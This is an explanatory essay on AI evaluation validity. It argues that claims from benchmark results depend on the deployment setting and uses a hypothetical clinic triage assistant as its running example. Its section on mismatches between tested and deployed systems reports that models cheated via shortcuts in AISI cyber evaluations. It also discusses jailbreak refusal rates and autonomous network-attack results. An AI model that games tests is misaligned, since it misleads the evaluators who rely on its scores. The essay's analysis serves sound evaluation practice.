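# How the deployment setting determines what AI test results can support

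## What a test result is and what a claim adds to it

Developers, buyers and regulators judge AI systems largely by testing them. A tester gives the system a set of tasks, scores its outputs and reports a number. The tasks often come from a benchmark, a standard set that many groups share so that they can compare systems. The number is a *result*, a record of what happened in that test under the conditions in which it was run. People who quote a result usually want to say more than this, about what the system can do or how it will behave in use. A *claim* is a statement that goes beyond the result in this way and on which someone may act. Many claims depend on the *deployment setting*, meaning the cases, users, tools, safeguards, scale and surroundings of the system's use.

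A hypothetical assistant reads the messages patients send to a clinic and sorts them by urgency. It correctly sorts 90% of such messages in a test. Someone might write any of three sentences based on that result.

"It sorted 90% of these messages correctly" needs very little: a sound answer key and an honest count.

"It will sort 90% of similar messages correctly" is an inference from a sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe it as a step from the empirical error, an average over the test items, to the expected error, an average over the whole distribution from which the items came:

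R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), taken as an estimate of R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, x a message, y its correct label, n the number of messages and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. The step is justified if the test items are independent of the model (for instance, it did not train on them), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 100 messages, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%, at the usual 95% confidence; with 1,000 messages, the range shrinks to about 88% to 92%.

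The word "similar" is harder because the same successes fit several descriptions, which agree on every item in the test but differ on the next case. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The assistant's 90% might reflect skill at "judging urgency" or skill at "judging urgency in tidy, single-topic messages that test authors wrote", and adding more items from the same authors would not distinguish between the two.

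The claim "It is safe to use in this clinic" needs all of the above and more. The clinic's messages must resemble the test's, and the clinic must run the same configured system, meaning the same model with the same prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. The kind of error in the other 10% of messages also matters. An assistant that errs only by marking routine messages urgent wastes staff time, while one that marks chest pain as routine may lead to a death, and both can score 90%. Someone also has to know the assistant's context of use (its role in the decision, and what other evidence staff use beside it) and how much harm the clinic would accept. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this last step as a separate decision inference, which requires a decision rule that reflects the real costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and has no bad systemic effects. An interpretation of the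 score can therefore be sound even when using the score to make the decision is not justified.

Their general formula is M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. The three sentences about the clinic all use the same measurement, but each needs more assumptions than the one before.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

*Validity* is how far evidence and reasoning support a given interpretation of a result for a given use. On this view, the validity of the 90% depends on how it is interpreted and used. It may be high when the figure is taken as evidence about further messages from the same source, but very low when it is taken as evidence of safety.

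The idea comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They thought testers' long-standing question, whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, was naive in at least one sense. They had in mind qualities such as anxiety, for which no single outcome is an adequate standard, so an investigator has to argue from many expected relations between the quality, other qualities and observable behaviour. But they allowed that where a theory ties a test's different uses together, success in one use lends some support to the others. If thirty scores on a vocational questionnaire all predicted careers in line with the theory, it would be quibbling to deny the thirty-first any credit.

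Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick wrote that validity concerns what scores mean and the actions people base on them. He treated whether that meaning holds from one setting to another as an empirical question. He named two threats to validity: a test may leave out part of the quality of interest, or it may pick up something irrelevant to it. His example of the second is a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading, so poor readers who know the subject score too low. But if the tester only wants to predict performance in a job that also requires reading, the reading demand in the same test becomes relevant.

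Michael Kane's 2013 account, on which both Reynolds and Freiesleben and Zezulka build, turned this into a procedure. An evaluator sets out the interpretation and use of a result as a chain of inferences, lists what each inference assumes, and looks for evidence on each assumption, especially the weakest. More ambitious claims need more support. Reynolds adds that when different people produce the evidence for different inferences, the inferences may not fit together even if each is sound. A benchmark study may show that a base model answers legal questions well, and a law firm may show that its lawyers catch errors in a different product's memos. Neither study supplies a premise for the other unless they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or someone justifies connecting them despite the differences. Reynolds's real case is legal-research software. Vendors advertised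 tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools retrieved real documents, and a preregistered evaluation later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Some people treat validity as a property of the test itself, rather than of how its results are interpreted. On their account, a test is valid when, for example, the quality it measures causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, with the first concerned with what a measurement is and the second with what anyone may infer from it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a result needs the account based on interpretation.

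Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, carried this apparatus over to AI. They begin with the object of the claim. It may be a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a given textbook, or a construct, an abstraction such as mathematical reasoning. They then use five kinds of validity, which are easiest to see in the clinic by imagining each one failing:

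- Content validity fails if the test contains no messages about children and the clinic treats children.
- Criterion validity fails if scores do not track an accepted standard, say the judgement of experienced triage nurses.
- Construct validity fails if the assistant scores well by spotting alarming words, and the claim is that it assesses clinical risk.
- External validity fails if the score does not carry over to another clinic or another year.
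- Consequential validity fails if acting on the score does damage, for instance by putting patients who write poor English at the back of the queue.

Their rule is that the wider the gap between what someone measured and what someone claims, the stronger the justification must be. They consider success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems a short step from success on textbook linear algebra, but a very long step from expert-level mathematical reasoning. Even the short step should be checked, since Olympiad problems rarely call for linear algebra. If the claim is about what was measured, in the same context, it is nearly enough to show that the test covers the relevant content. If the context differs, the claim also needs evidence of external validity, and this is where the deployment setting enters their scheme.

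GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Even experts with doctorates answer only about 65% of them correctly. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions. They want more evidence before anyone claims that the model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences, and they find the claim of general reasoning largely unsupported. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. The brief also says that GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but their longer paper, probably rightly, treats this as unverified until someone compares GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests.

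Construct claims are the hardest to support, partly because AI testing mostly lacks the kind of theory that let Cronbach and Meehl treat evidence from one use of a test as support for another. Testers can still check correlations, since two benchmarks for the same ability should rank models similarly and benchmarks for unrelated abilities should not. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these checks to 56 benchmarks and finds that the checks can expose substantial problems in individual benchmarks. But a weak correlation between benchmarks for the same ability may mean either that the measurement is poor or that the ability has loosely connected parts.

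### Where the setting enters a measurement

In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) propose that most evaluations measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. This template makes the setting explicit. Their examples include a tutoring system's average performance on questions from the Korean university entrance exam in mathematics, and the prevalence of stereotyping in a search system's outputs in its current US deployment. For the clinic, a tester would measure the share (amount) of correct urgency judgements (concept) on messages (instances) drawn from those that patients send to this clinic (population).

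The deployment setting matters mainly because it determines the population a claim is about. Suppose a team wants to know how often a search assistant stereotypes people in ordinary use, but samples from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the team will probably overestimate the rate by a wide margin. The same sample would suit a team that wanted material for designing safeguards.

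The other slots can also depend on the setting. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats AI evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement and separates four levels: the loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. "Urgent" is a loose concept. One clinic may define it as "needs a reply today" and another as "needs an ambulance", so the second clinic could easily misread a score from a test built on the first definition. Wallach and colleagues say that AI developers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, which leaves it unclear exactly what the score measures. They hold that nobody can judge validity without knowing the context, including the reasons for measuring, and that a new context reopens the question.

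Before a new system is released, logs from an older one are an unreliable sample of how people will use it, because what users type depends on the system's previous response, and the new system will respond differently. Testers often use simulated users instead, but they then have to validate the simulation.

Chouldechova and colleagues state that the template does not specify what to measure or what decision a measurement should inform. Someone can fill in all four slots correctly and still have no answer to the question about safety. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) similarly argues that adoption decisions often rest on figures that look rigorous but give little guidance about a particular deployment.

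### Six kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Said of the clinic's assistant | Does it need a deployment setting? |
|---|---|---|
| It can do X | It can recognise a stroke from a patient's description | No |
| It cannot do X | It cannot judge urgency from a photograph of a rash | No, but it needs a stated level of effort |
| It will usually do X in this setting | It will sort nine in ten of our messages correctly | Yes |
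| It will almost never do Y | It will almost never put an emergency in the routine pile | Yes |
| It is better than an alternative | It sorts better than our reception staff | Depends on the alternative |
| Using it improves an outcome | Urgent patients get care sooner because we use it | Yes |

One success can show that a system *can* do X, provided it didn't come from a lucky guess, a leaked answer or a scoring error. It gives almost no information about how often the system would succeed. "Can" also changes meaning when X is abstract. One solution is enough to establish "it can solve this problem", but "it can reason" is a claim about a construct and raises the same problems as GPQA did.

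Failing at a task in a test does not establish that the task cannot be done. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, entrants submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds from a long-running survey. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that these scores do not prove such lives unpredictable. The data covered 4,242 families and 12,942 variables, too few families for so many variables, and when researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong social network outside her immediate family. The results support a narrower claim, that predictions from the data usually available will very likely be poor. Claims that an AI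 system cannot do something need to be narrowed in the same way, because a better prompt, another tool or more attempts might have changed the result. A tester can defend the claim that the system failed with the tools and effort used in the test.

*Usually* is a claim about a rate, and rates depend on the population. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, by imitating the original collection method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. Since performance can drop that much even on a careful imitation, we shouldn't assume it will drop less on a clinic's inbox, which has its own mix of cases.

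A claim that a system *almost never* fails is also about a rate, but a test of ordinary size can hardly support it. A few hundred messages will most likely contain no example of a failure that occurs in one message in ten thousand, so finding no failures in them is weak evidence for the claim. Red-teaming can disprove the claim that a system never fails by provoking a single failure, but that failure doesn't settle whether the system almost never fails.

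Rankings of models can carry over to new test data better than their scores do. On the rebuilt ImageNet, scores fell but the ranking held, and other image benchmarks show a similar pattern. But rankings are not always stable. When analysts resampled the test data of the Fragile Families Challenge, the winner for school grades changed in more than half of the samples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), drawing on a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, reports that many published comparisons lack the uncertainty analysis needed to support a strong claim that one model is better than another. Even a stable ranking of models may leave out a clinic's alternative, which is often a receptionist or a nurse who never took the test.

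A claim that using the system *improves an outcome* is about cause and effect in the clinic that uses the assistant. The assistant could sort well and still change nothing if staff ignore it or no appointments are free. The evidence has to compare what happens to patients with and without the assistant.

Some claims don't need a deployment setting, such as a record of a test or the claim that a system can do a specific thing. The second kind may matter to a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities before anyone has chosen where to deploy the model. Claims about engineering progress in computer vision don't need one either, and Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet rankings as evidence for them.

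## Writing down the claim and the setting before testing

Anyone who makes a claim about a system in use has to say which use they mean. Doing this before the test takes more work than doing it afterwards, but it makes the claim much harder to adjust to fit the results.

From here on, the hypothetical assistant that sorts patients' messages works for a group of clinics that receives 1,000 messages a day, 2% of them urgent. The assistant marks each message urgent or routine, passes the urgent ones to staff and answers the routine ones itself. In a test on 2,000 messages, half of them urgent, it caught 95% of the urgent messages and correctly marked 90% of the routine ones. None of its replies told a patient with an emergency that they needed no care.

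### Five steps, in order

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing before they do anything else. The reason affects every later choice, including the benchmark, the scoring and the report. Evaluators should then define what they want to measure and list what they are leaving out, which limits in advance what anyone can claim from the result. This advice is about testing models, and it expands into five steps for a system in a particular workplace.

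1. Name the decision. The clinics must decide whether the assistant may answer routine messages without a nurse reading its replies first. "Should we buy it?" is too vague, since they could also buy it and have nurses approve every reply. They also need an alternative to compare it with. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for planning the use of AI agents, suggest conventional automation or a service that people deliver.
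2. State the claim in words that evidence could contradict. For instance: "Working alone, the assistant sends nearly all urgent messages to staff and almost never tells a patient with an emergency that no care is needed."
3. Describe the setting. This covers who writes the messages and in which languages, how many are urgent, which model, prompts and tools the clinics will run, and who reads the urgent messages and how soon.
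4. Separate what a tester can check beforehand from what people can only observe in use. A tester can check the sorting on stored messages. Stored messages can't show whether patients will follow the assistant's advice, or whether staff will stop looking at the routine pile after a few quiet weeks.
5. Fix the acceptance threshold, meaning the result the assistant must reach before the clinics say yes. They need a minimum share of urgent messages caught, a limit on false alarms and a limit on dangerous replies. They also need to decide whether the estimate alone must clear the threshold or its whole margin of error must.

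Cuneo and colleagues offer a useful checklist for the finished document, which should state the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the system version and the treatment of uncertainty.

The fifth step usually involves a trade-off. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. A firm that is afraid of missing strong candidates will want high recall (the share of strong candidates that the software finds), while a firm that wants a clean shortlist will want high precision (the share of the shortlist that is strong). The clinics face the same choice, because an assistant that flags more messages will catch more urgent ones but also send staff more routine ones. A test can measure how many extra routine messages staff would get for each additional urgent one caught, but the clinics have to decide how many are acceptable.

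Mistakes in the first two steps probably do the most harm. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, tried out draft guidance on benchmark tests written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tested language models that recommend houses to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means guiding buyers of different races towards different areas. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, NFHA concluded that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why, and that even a well-run evaluation could miss the worst harms if those decisions were wrong. The letter is advocacy and gives no figures, but its argument hardly depends on them, because a flawless test of recommendation quality will not find steering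 if nobody has written it into the claim. NFHA also wants legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives, and the clinics would benefit from consulting a triage nurse and some patients when setting theirs.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the clinics skip all of this. The developer runs the test, then looks through the 50 urgent messages the assistant missed. Thirty of them concern children, who account for 200 of the 1,000 urgent messages. The developer now describes the product as an assistant for adult patients, recalculates, and reports that it caught 780 of 800 urgent messages, or 97.5%.

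The arithmetic is correct, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Narrowing the scope may be the right response to a failed test, and Cuneo and colleagues list it as one, along with redesign, stronger controls and a decision not to deploy. But these clinics treat children. The new claim fits the test result but no longer fits the clinics, and a reader who sees only the final sentence can't tell that the scope was changed. A description of the setting written before the test would make the mismatch obvious.

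Smaller gaps are more likely to mislead because luck alone can produce them. Suppose the developer divides the messages in 20 ways, such as by clinic, weekday or length, and none of these factors affects the assistant's performance. If each division independently has a 5% chance of showing a marked difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A boundary chosen this way will make the assistant look better than it is, and the gain will probably disappear on new messages. Anyone who redraws the setting after a test therefore needs a new test inside the new boundary.

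The developer is also free to choose which result to report. They could lead with 95%, 90% or the overall accuracy of 92.5%, and if nobody set a threshold beforehand, they could declare any of these figures good enough.

Evaluators can still learn from a test after writing down the claim and the setting. The International Network accepts that they sometimes have to refine prompts or scoring rules over several runs, and asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A surprising pattern in the errors is also worth reporting, as a hypothesis to check in the next test.

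### Four ways to describe a setting

Several fields have developed their own ways of carrying out the third step. They differ mostly in whose knowledge goes into the description.

Drug regulators use the term *context of use*. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies that use an AI model to support a decision about a drug to first state the question the model will help answer. They then describe the model's specific role and scope, including whether other evidence, such as a clinical study, will also inform the answer. The FDA uses this description to judge how much risk the model carries. Of the four, context of use is the most exact about the decision.

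Engineers of automated vehicles specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they designed the vehicle to work, such as certain types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Its great advantage is that someone can often check during a drive whether the vehicle is inside the domain, and stop if it begins to snow. But the domain only sets limits, so two cities can both fall within it even if one has ten times as many children crossing the road. Cuneo and colleagues propose a similar "operating envelope" for AI agents, which lists the actions an agent may take and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person.

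The EU's AI Act relies on *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material count as statements of that purpose. A provider that advertises an assistant for "all patient messages" would struggle to argue later that it meant adults only. Cuneo and colleagues note that an organisation's duties depend partly on this purpose and partly on the organisation's role. One weakness is that the provider writes the description but the customer decides how the system is used. The Act partly addresses this through a separate concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse.

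In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz propose that a team interview the people who will choose, use, oversee or be affected by a system, read the organisation's policies and logs, and summarise the findings in a *Context Brief*. In their invented but realistic example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees is hiring rail operations controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions. An outside vendor's tool scores and ranks the applicants, and staff can query it through a chatbot.

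The team begins with worries in people's own words, such as "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?", and turns each into something an evaluator can define and observe. The worry about rework becomes a measure of productivity, and a worry about staff losing their skills becomes a measure of over-reliance. The brief then describes how harm could occur. Staff who are short of time may accept the ranking without checking it. A chatbot summary may influence their view of a candidate before they open the application. The selection criteria may not match the skill the job most needs, managing disruption on the railway. Finally, the brief lists what nobody knows yet, including how often staff overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records those decisions.

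A benchmark of ranking accuracy would address almost none of this. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz argue that over-reliance under work pressure needs to be observed in the field, while computer tests may be enough to assess the tool's basic behaviour without people. The example also shows why a customer should look beyond the vendor's description. The intended use covers ranking applicants before interviews and supporting the staff who screen them, but according to the brief, people also consult the chatbot during hiring meetings.

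For the clinics, the four descriptions might look like this:

| Description | What it could record | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The assistant alone decides which messages staff see | How staff behave when they are busy |
| Operational design domain | Written messages in English, during opening hours | How often each kind of message arrives, and what a mistake costs |
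| Intended purpose | The developer's statement that the assistant sorts messages and answers routine ones | What the clinics really do with it |
| Context Brief | Staff trust the routine pile and nobody logs corrections | The score at which the clinics would refuse the assistant |

The share of messages that are urgent and the acceptance threshold are easy to leave out of all four. The sample brief for the rail operator lists overrides as important but doesn't give a rate that would stop the roll-out, and Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz leave final metrics to the evaluation that follows. EU law covers thresholds separately from the definition of intended purpose. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. The clinics would probably do best to start with the context of use, because it is short,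 then add the boundary and the two numbers, and use interviews to find out what the developer couldn't have known.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces NIST AI 200-2, a draft of a general method that covers the whole sequence. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation works through four stages to build its own assessment, in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks" that relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the clinics, an Event might be a replay of last month's messages, a Tool the program that scores the sorting, and a Block the missed emergencies.

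Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". Organisations therefore set objectives before they measure anything, and in the last stage they consider what the results mean for their decision. NIST does not prescribe a standard set of tests. It also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people treat it as a target.

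Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, considers this flexibility the method's main value and worries that companies will turn the method into a checklist anyway. He would rather have managers ask what they were trying to learn, why they chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they didn't test. Customers who receive a vendor's report could usefully ask the same questions. But the flexibility also means that two clinics could both follow the four stages conscientiously and produce assessments that nobody can compare, and that an organisation can complete all four by setting itself easy objectives. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. The draft illustrates the method with one constructed example, so we don't yet know whether organisations make better decisions with it.

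### Reporting the claim

After the test, the written claim has to survive being quoted. Here is a poor claim from the assistant's test:

> The assistant is 92.5% accurate, never gives dangerous advice and is safe for sorting patient messages.

The 92.5% averages two rates over a mix of messages that was half urgent, which no clinic receives. "Never" rests on a count of zero in one test, and "safe" has no threshold behind it. The sentence also leaves out the version and the fact that the assistant answers patients by itself. An adequate claim is longer:

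> We tested this version of the assistant, with the prompts and tools listed, on 2,000 messages, half of them urgent. It caught 95% of the urgent messages and correctly passed 90% of the routine ones. We expect similar rates at clinics that run the same version and whose urgent and routine messages are each similar to those in the test, even though only about 2% of their messages are urgent. None of the replies told a patient with an emergency that no care was needed, but this test alone does not show that such replies are rare enough to accept. We did not study what patients do after reading a reply.

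This would justify a trial in which nurses read every reply, but it doesn't justify letting the assistant work alone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that every claim about a result specify which of these two arrangements it concerns. According to the comment, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but inadequate as a replacement.

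They would also ask how many times the tester ran each message. The Princeton group evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often gets different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. For the clinics, an assistant that misses the same 50 urgent messages every time is easier to manage than an equally accurate one that misses a different 50 each time, because staff can look for the pattern and route such messages to a nurse. The group also found that reliability had improved only slightly in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily, so a better score for a new version does not mean that it behaves more consistently.

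The draft that the Princeton researchers and NFHA were commenting on is the closest thing to official American guidance on such wording. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The third part includes the practice of reporting qualified claims. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, this means not generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope. Smith adds that NIST also wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to document at the outset how they will use the results. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The NIST centre responsible for the draft lists none among its recent announcements, and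 the International Network was still citing the draft in July.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses, the uses it is unsuited to, and its results for different groups of people. Someone has to fill in each model's card by hand. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead assembles records automatically from existing databases of benchmarks, test runs and models. The system links a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the exact subset of questions and the scoring rule behind the figure.

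The roughly 100,000 results in the system show how little most reports contain. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation sought. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same thing, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the groups. The databases may omit some details that the original reports include. Even so, a reader who relies on the public record often can't tell which conditions a claim depends on.

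An Evaluation Card does not show whether anyone wrote the claim before seeing the result. The underlying framework includes preregistration, the practice of filing a plan before a study begins, but Reuel and colleagues leave it to separate registries because they want to fill the cards from material that evaluators already publish. The clinics could ask the developer for a dated copy of the plan. General statements about safety need the same check. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. A reader needs to know which set the company chose and when it chose it.

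### When the developer cannot know the setting

Developers of general-purpose models have a serious objection, which is that they cannot describe every deployment setting in advance. They sell one model to thousands of customers, who use it to draft contracts, tutor children and sort patients' messages.

NIST largely concedes the point in its outline of a possible standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). A developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the developer's technical insight. The outline also distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. Validation requires a known use and context, so a developer who knows nothing about the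 clinics can verify a model but can't validate it for them.

It can, however, make conditional claims, such as "if the messages resemble those in the test and a nurse reads every reply, expect similar results." Such a claim is honest, takes little effort to make, and gives customers something to check. But it does not establish that any particular clinic meets the conditions, and a customer in a hurry may repeat the expected results without mentioning the conditions. A clinic that met the conditions in March may also have stopped having nurses read the replies by June.

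For some dangers, a developer can try to make the setting matter less by making a *worst-case capability claim*. Testers look for the most a model can do with good prompts and useful tools. If it still cannot help with a serious cyberattack, for example, ordinary customers are unlikely to get such help from it. The International Network describes how evaluators doing this may adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals or help the model understand the task. A finding that the model cannot do something holds only for the tools and effort the testers used. If testers find that the model *can* do the dangerous thing, the setting matters again, because the risk depends on who has access and which safeguards are in place. The approach is also of little use to the clinics, which need to know how often ordinary patients would receive a dangerous reply.

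The remaining reply is to *divide the work* between developer and deployer. The developer tests the model, names the version and publishes the conditions and known failures, and the deployer describes its own setting and tests there. This is the most sensible arrangement for most uses, but neither party may do some of the necessary testing. Suppose a software company buys the model, writes the prompts that turn it into the assistant, and sells it to the clinics. The developer has tested the model without those prompts and the clinics have watched their staff use the product, but perhaps nobody has tested the prompts. Deployers may also lack the skills to do their part. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz note that many organisations have no evaluation staff and rely on whatever assessment tools are available, which rarely address the questions they care about most.

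So developers cannot be expected to foresee every use, but they should still state which conditions they tested. EU policy does not exempt them from thinking about use either. The International Network notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

Specifying the claim and the setting takes work, and no one seems to have measured how much. A Context Brief requires a team with technical, measurement and interviewing skills. AI can summarise policies and logs beforehand, but the team usually learns about informal workarounds and the effects of time pressure only by talking to people. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz warn that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date, and that office politics may limit what people are willing to put in writing. They have not yet tried the method in a real deployment, and Cuneo and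 colleagues say that studies must still establish whether their own method improves decisions.

For a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes, writing a full brief would take more work than fixing the mistakes it would prevent. Mistakes would be much more serious for the clinics, but they could still start with a page that a nurse, a receptionist and whoever runs the software write together before anyone looks at a score. They could then pay for field observation only where the writers had to guess.

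## Checking that the system tested is the system deployed

The clinics now have a written claim about one version of the assistant, "with the prompts and tools listed". Before relying on it, they need to compare that list with the system they are about to switch on. They must check six things and account for any differences: the model version, the prompts, the tools and permissions, the safeguards, the time and computing power the system may use, and the opposition it will meet.

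Whether a mismatch makes the system look better or worse than it will be in use depends on the claim. Suppose the testers let the assistant read each patient's medical record, but the clinics' software won't. The test will then overstate how well the assistant sorts messages. But the assistant also had more chances to reveal private details to the wrong person during the test than it will have at the clinics, so if it revealed none, that result is more reassuring.

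### Six possible mismatches

Different versions of a model can share a product name. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had solved one simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts and had failed to complete another. A later checkpoint (a saved state of a model) with the same name solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the first change could easily be luck, but no model had ever completed the second simulation before. Old tests tend to understate what a newer version can do, so they are weak evidence that it can't do something dangerous. The effect of an update on routine work is harder to predict. An update might improve the assistant's sorting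 overall but make it worse at sorting messages from parents of small children.

Testers who spend weeks refining a prompt will usually get better work from a model than a customer who writes one in an afternoon, so their result overstates what the customer will get. When testers report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the usual worry is that they missed it because their prompt was poor. Prompts also affect how a system responds to people. The software company that built the clinics' assistant may have told it to keep replies short and reassuring, which suits requests for repeat prescriptions but could be disastrous for a patient with chest pain. If the developer tested the model without that instruction, finding no dangerous replies is poor evidence that the assistant will be safe in the clinics.

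If a system has tools in the test that it won't have in use, it will look more useful than it is. Permissions that it has only in use are a worse problem, because the test could not have revealed the failures they allow. For example, an assistant that could only label messages during testing could not have cancelled somebody's appointment. Access can also let a system cheat. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a system that reaches an answer by a shortcut missing from real use will look more able than it is.

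Testing with safeguards off overstates what the public can get from a product, and the overstatement is larger when the safeguards hold well. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get forbidden help out of a model, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so the refusal rate does not measure the share of attackers who will fail. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, so safeguards differ between customers. Safeguards can also make a system less useful. A filter that blocks discussion of overdoses would stop the assistant from handling some of the clinics' most urgent messages, and a test without the filter would not reveal this.

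Testers usually limit how much computing a model uses by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. AISI has found that raising these caps changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A tight cap therefore understates what a patient user with money could get from a model. The clinics face the opposite risk, that tests will overstate how well the assistant performs in use, because the developer might let it reason for a minute about each test message but only a few seconds in the product to save money.

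Opposition includes people who defend a target against the system and people who try to exploit the system. A test that leaves them out overstates how well the system will perform. These people need not be malicious. Once patients learn that certain words get a same-day reply, some will use them for routine requests, and the assistant will raise more false alarms than it did in tests on messages from people who had never heard of it.

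### What AISI concluded from its cyber tests

AISI's tests illustrate these differences well, because the institute publishes many of its test conditions and limits its conclusions accordingly. A model receives a goal in a simulated network, which AISI calls a *cyber range*, and works towards it over many steps without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The December report covers Zero Energy, a harder range that took five months to design, build and secure.

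| | The Last Ones (April 2026) | Zero Energy (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended, with a planted weakness | Hardened, with no planted route in |
| Complete solutions | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 runs that finished; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
| Budget or cost | Cap of 100 million tokens | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
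| Active defenders | None | None |
| Starting position | Access to the network | More access than intended, because of a setup error |

In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. Each qualification corresponds to a condition of the test. AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the range had no defenders or defensive tools and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also expected better results with a bigger budget, because performance was still improving when the model reached the budget cap. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so it is useful to know that it also completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

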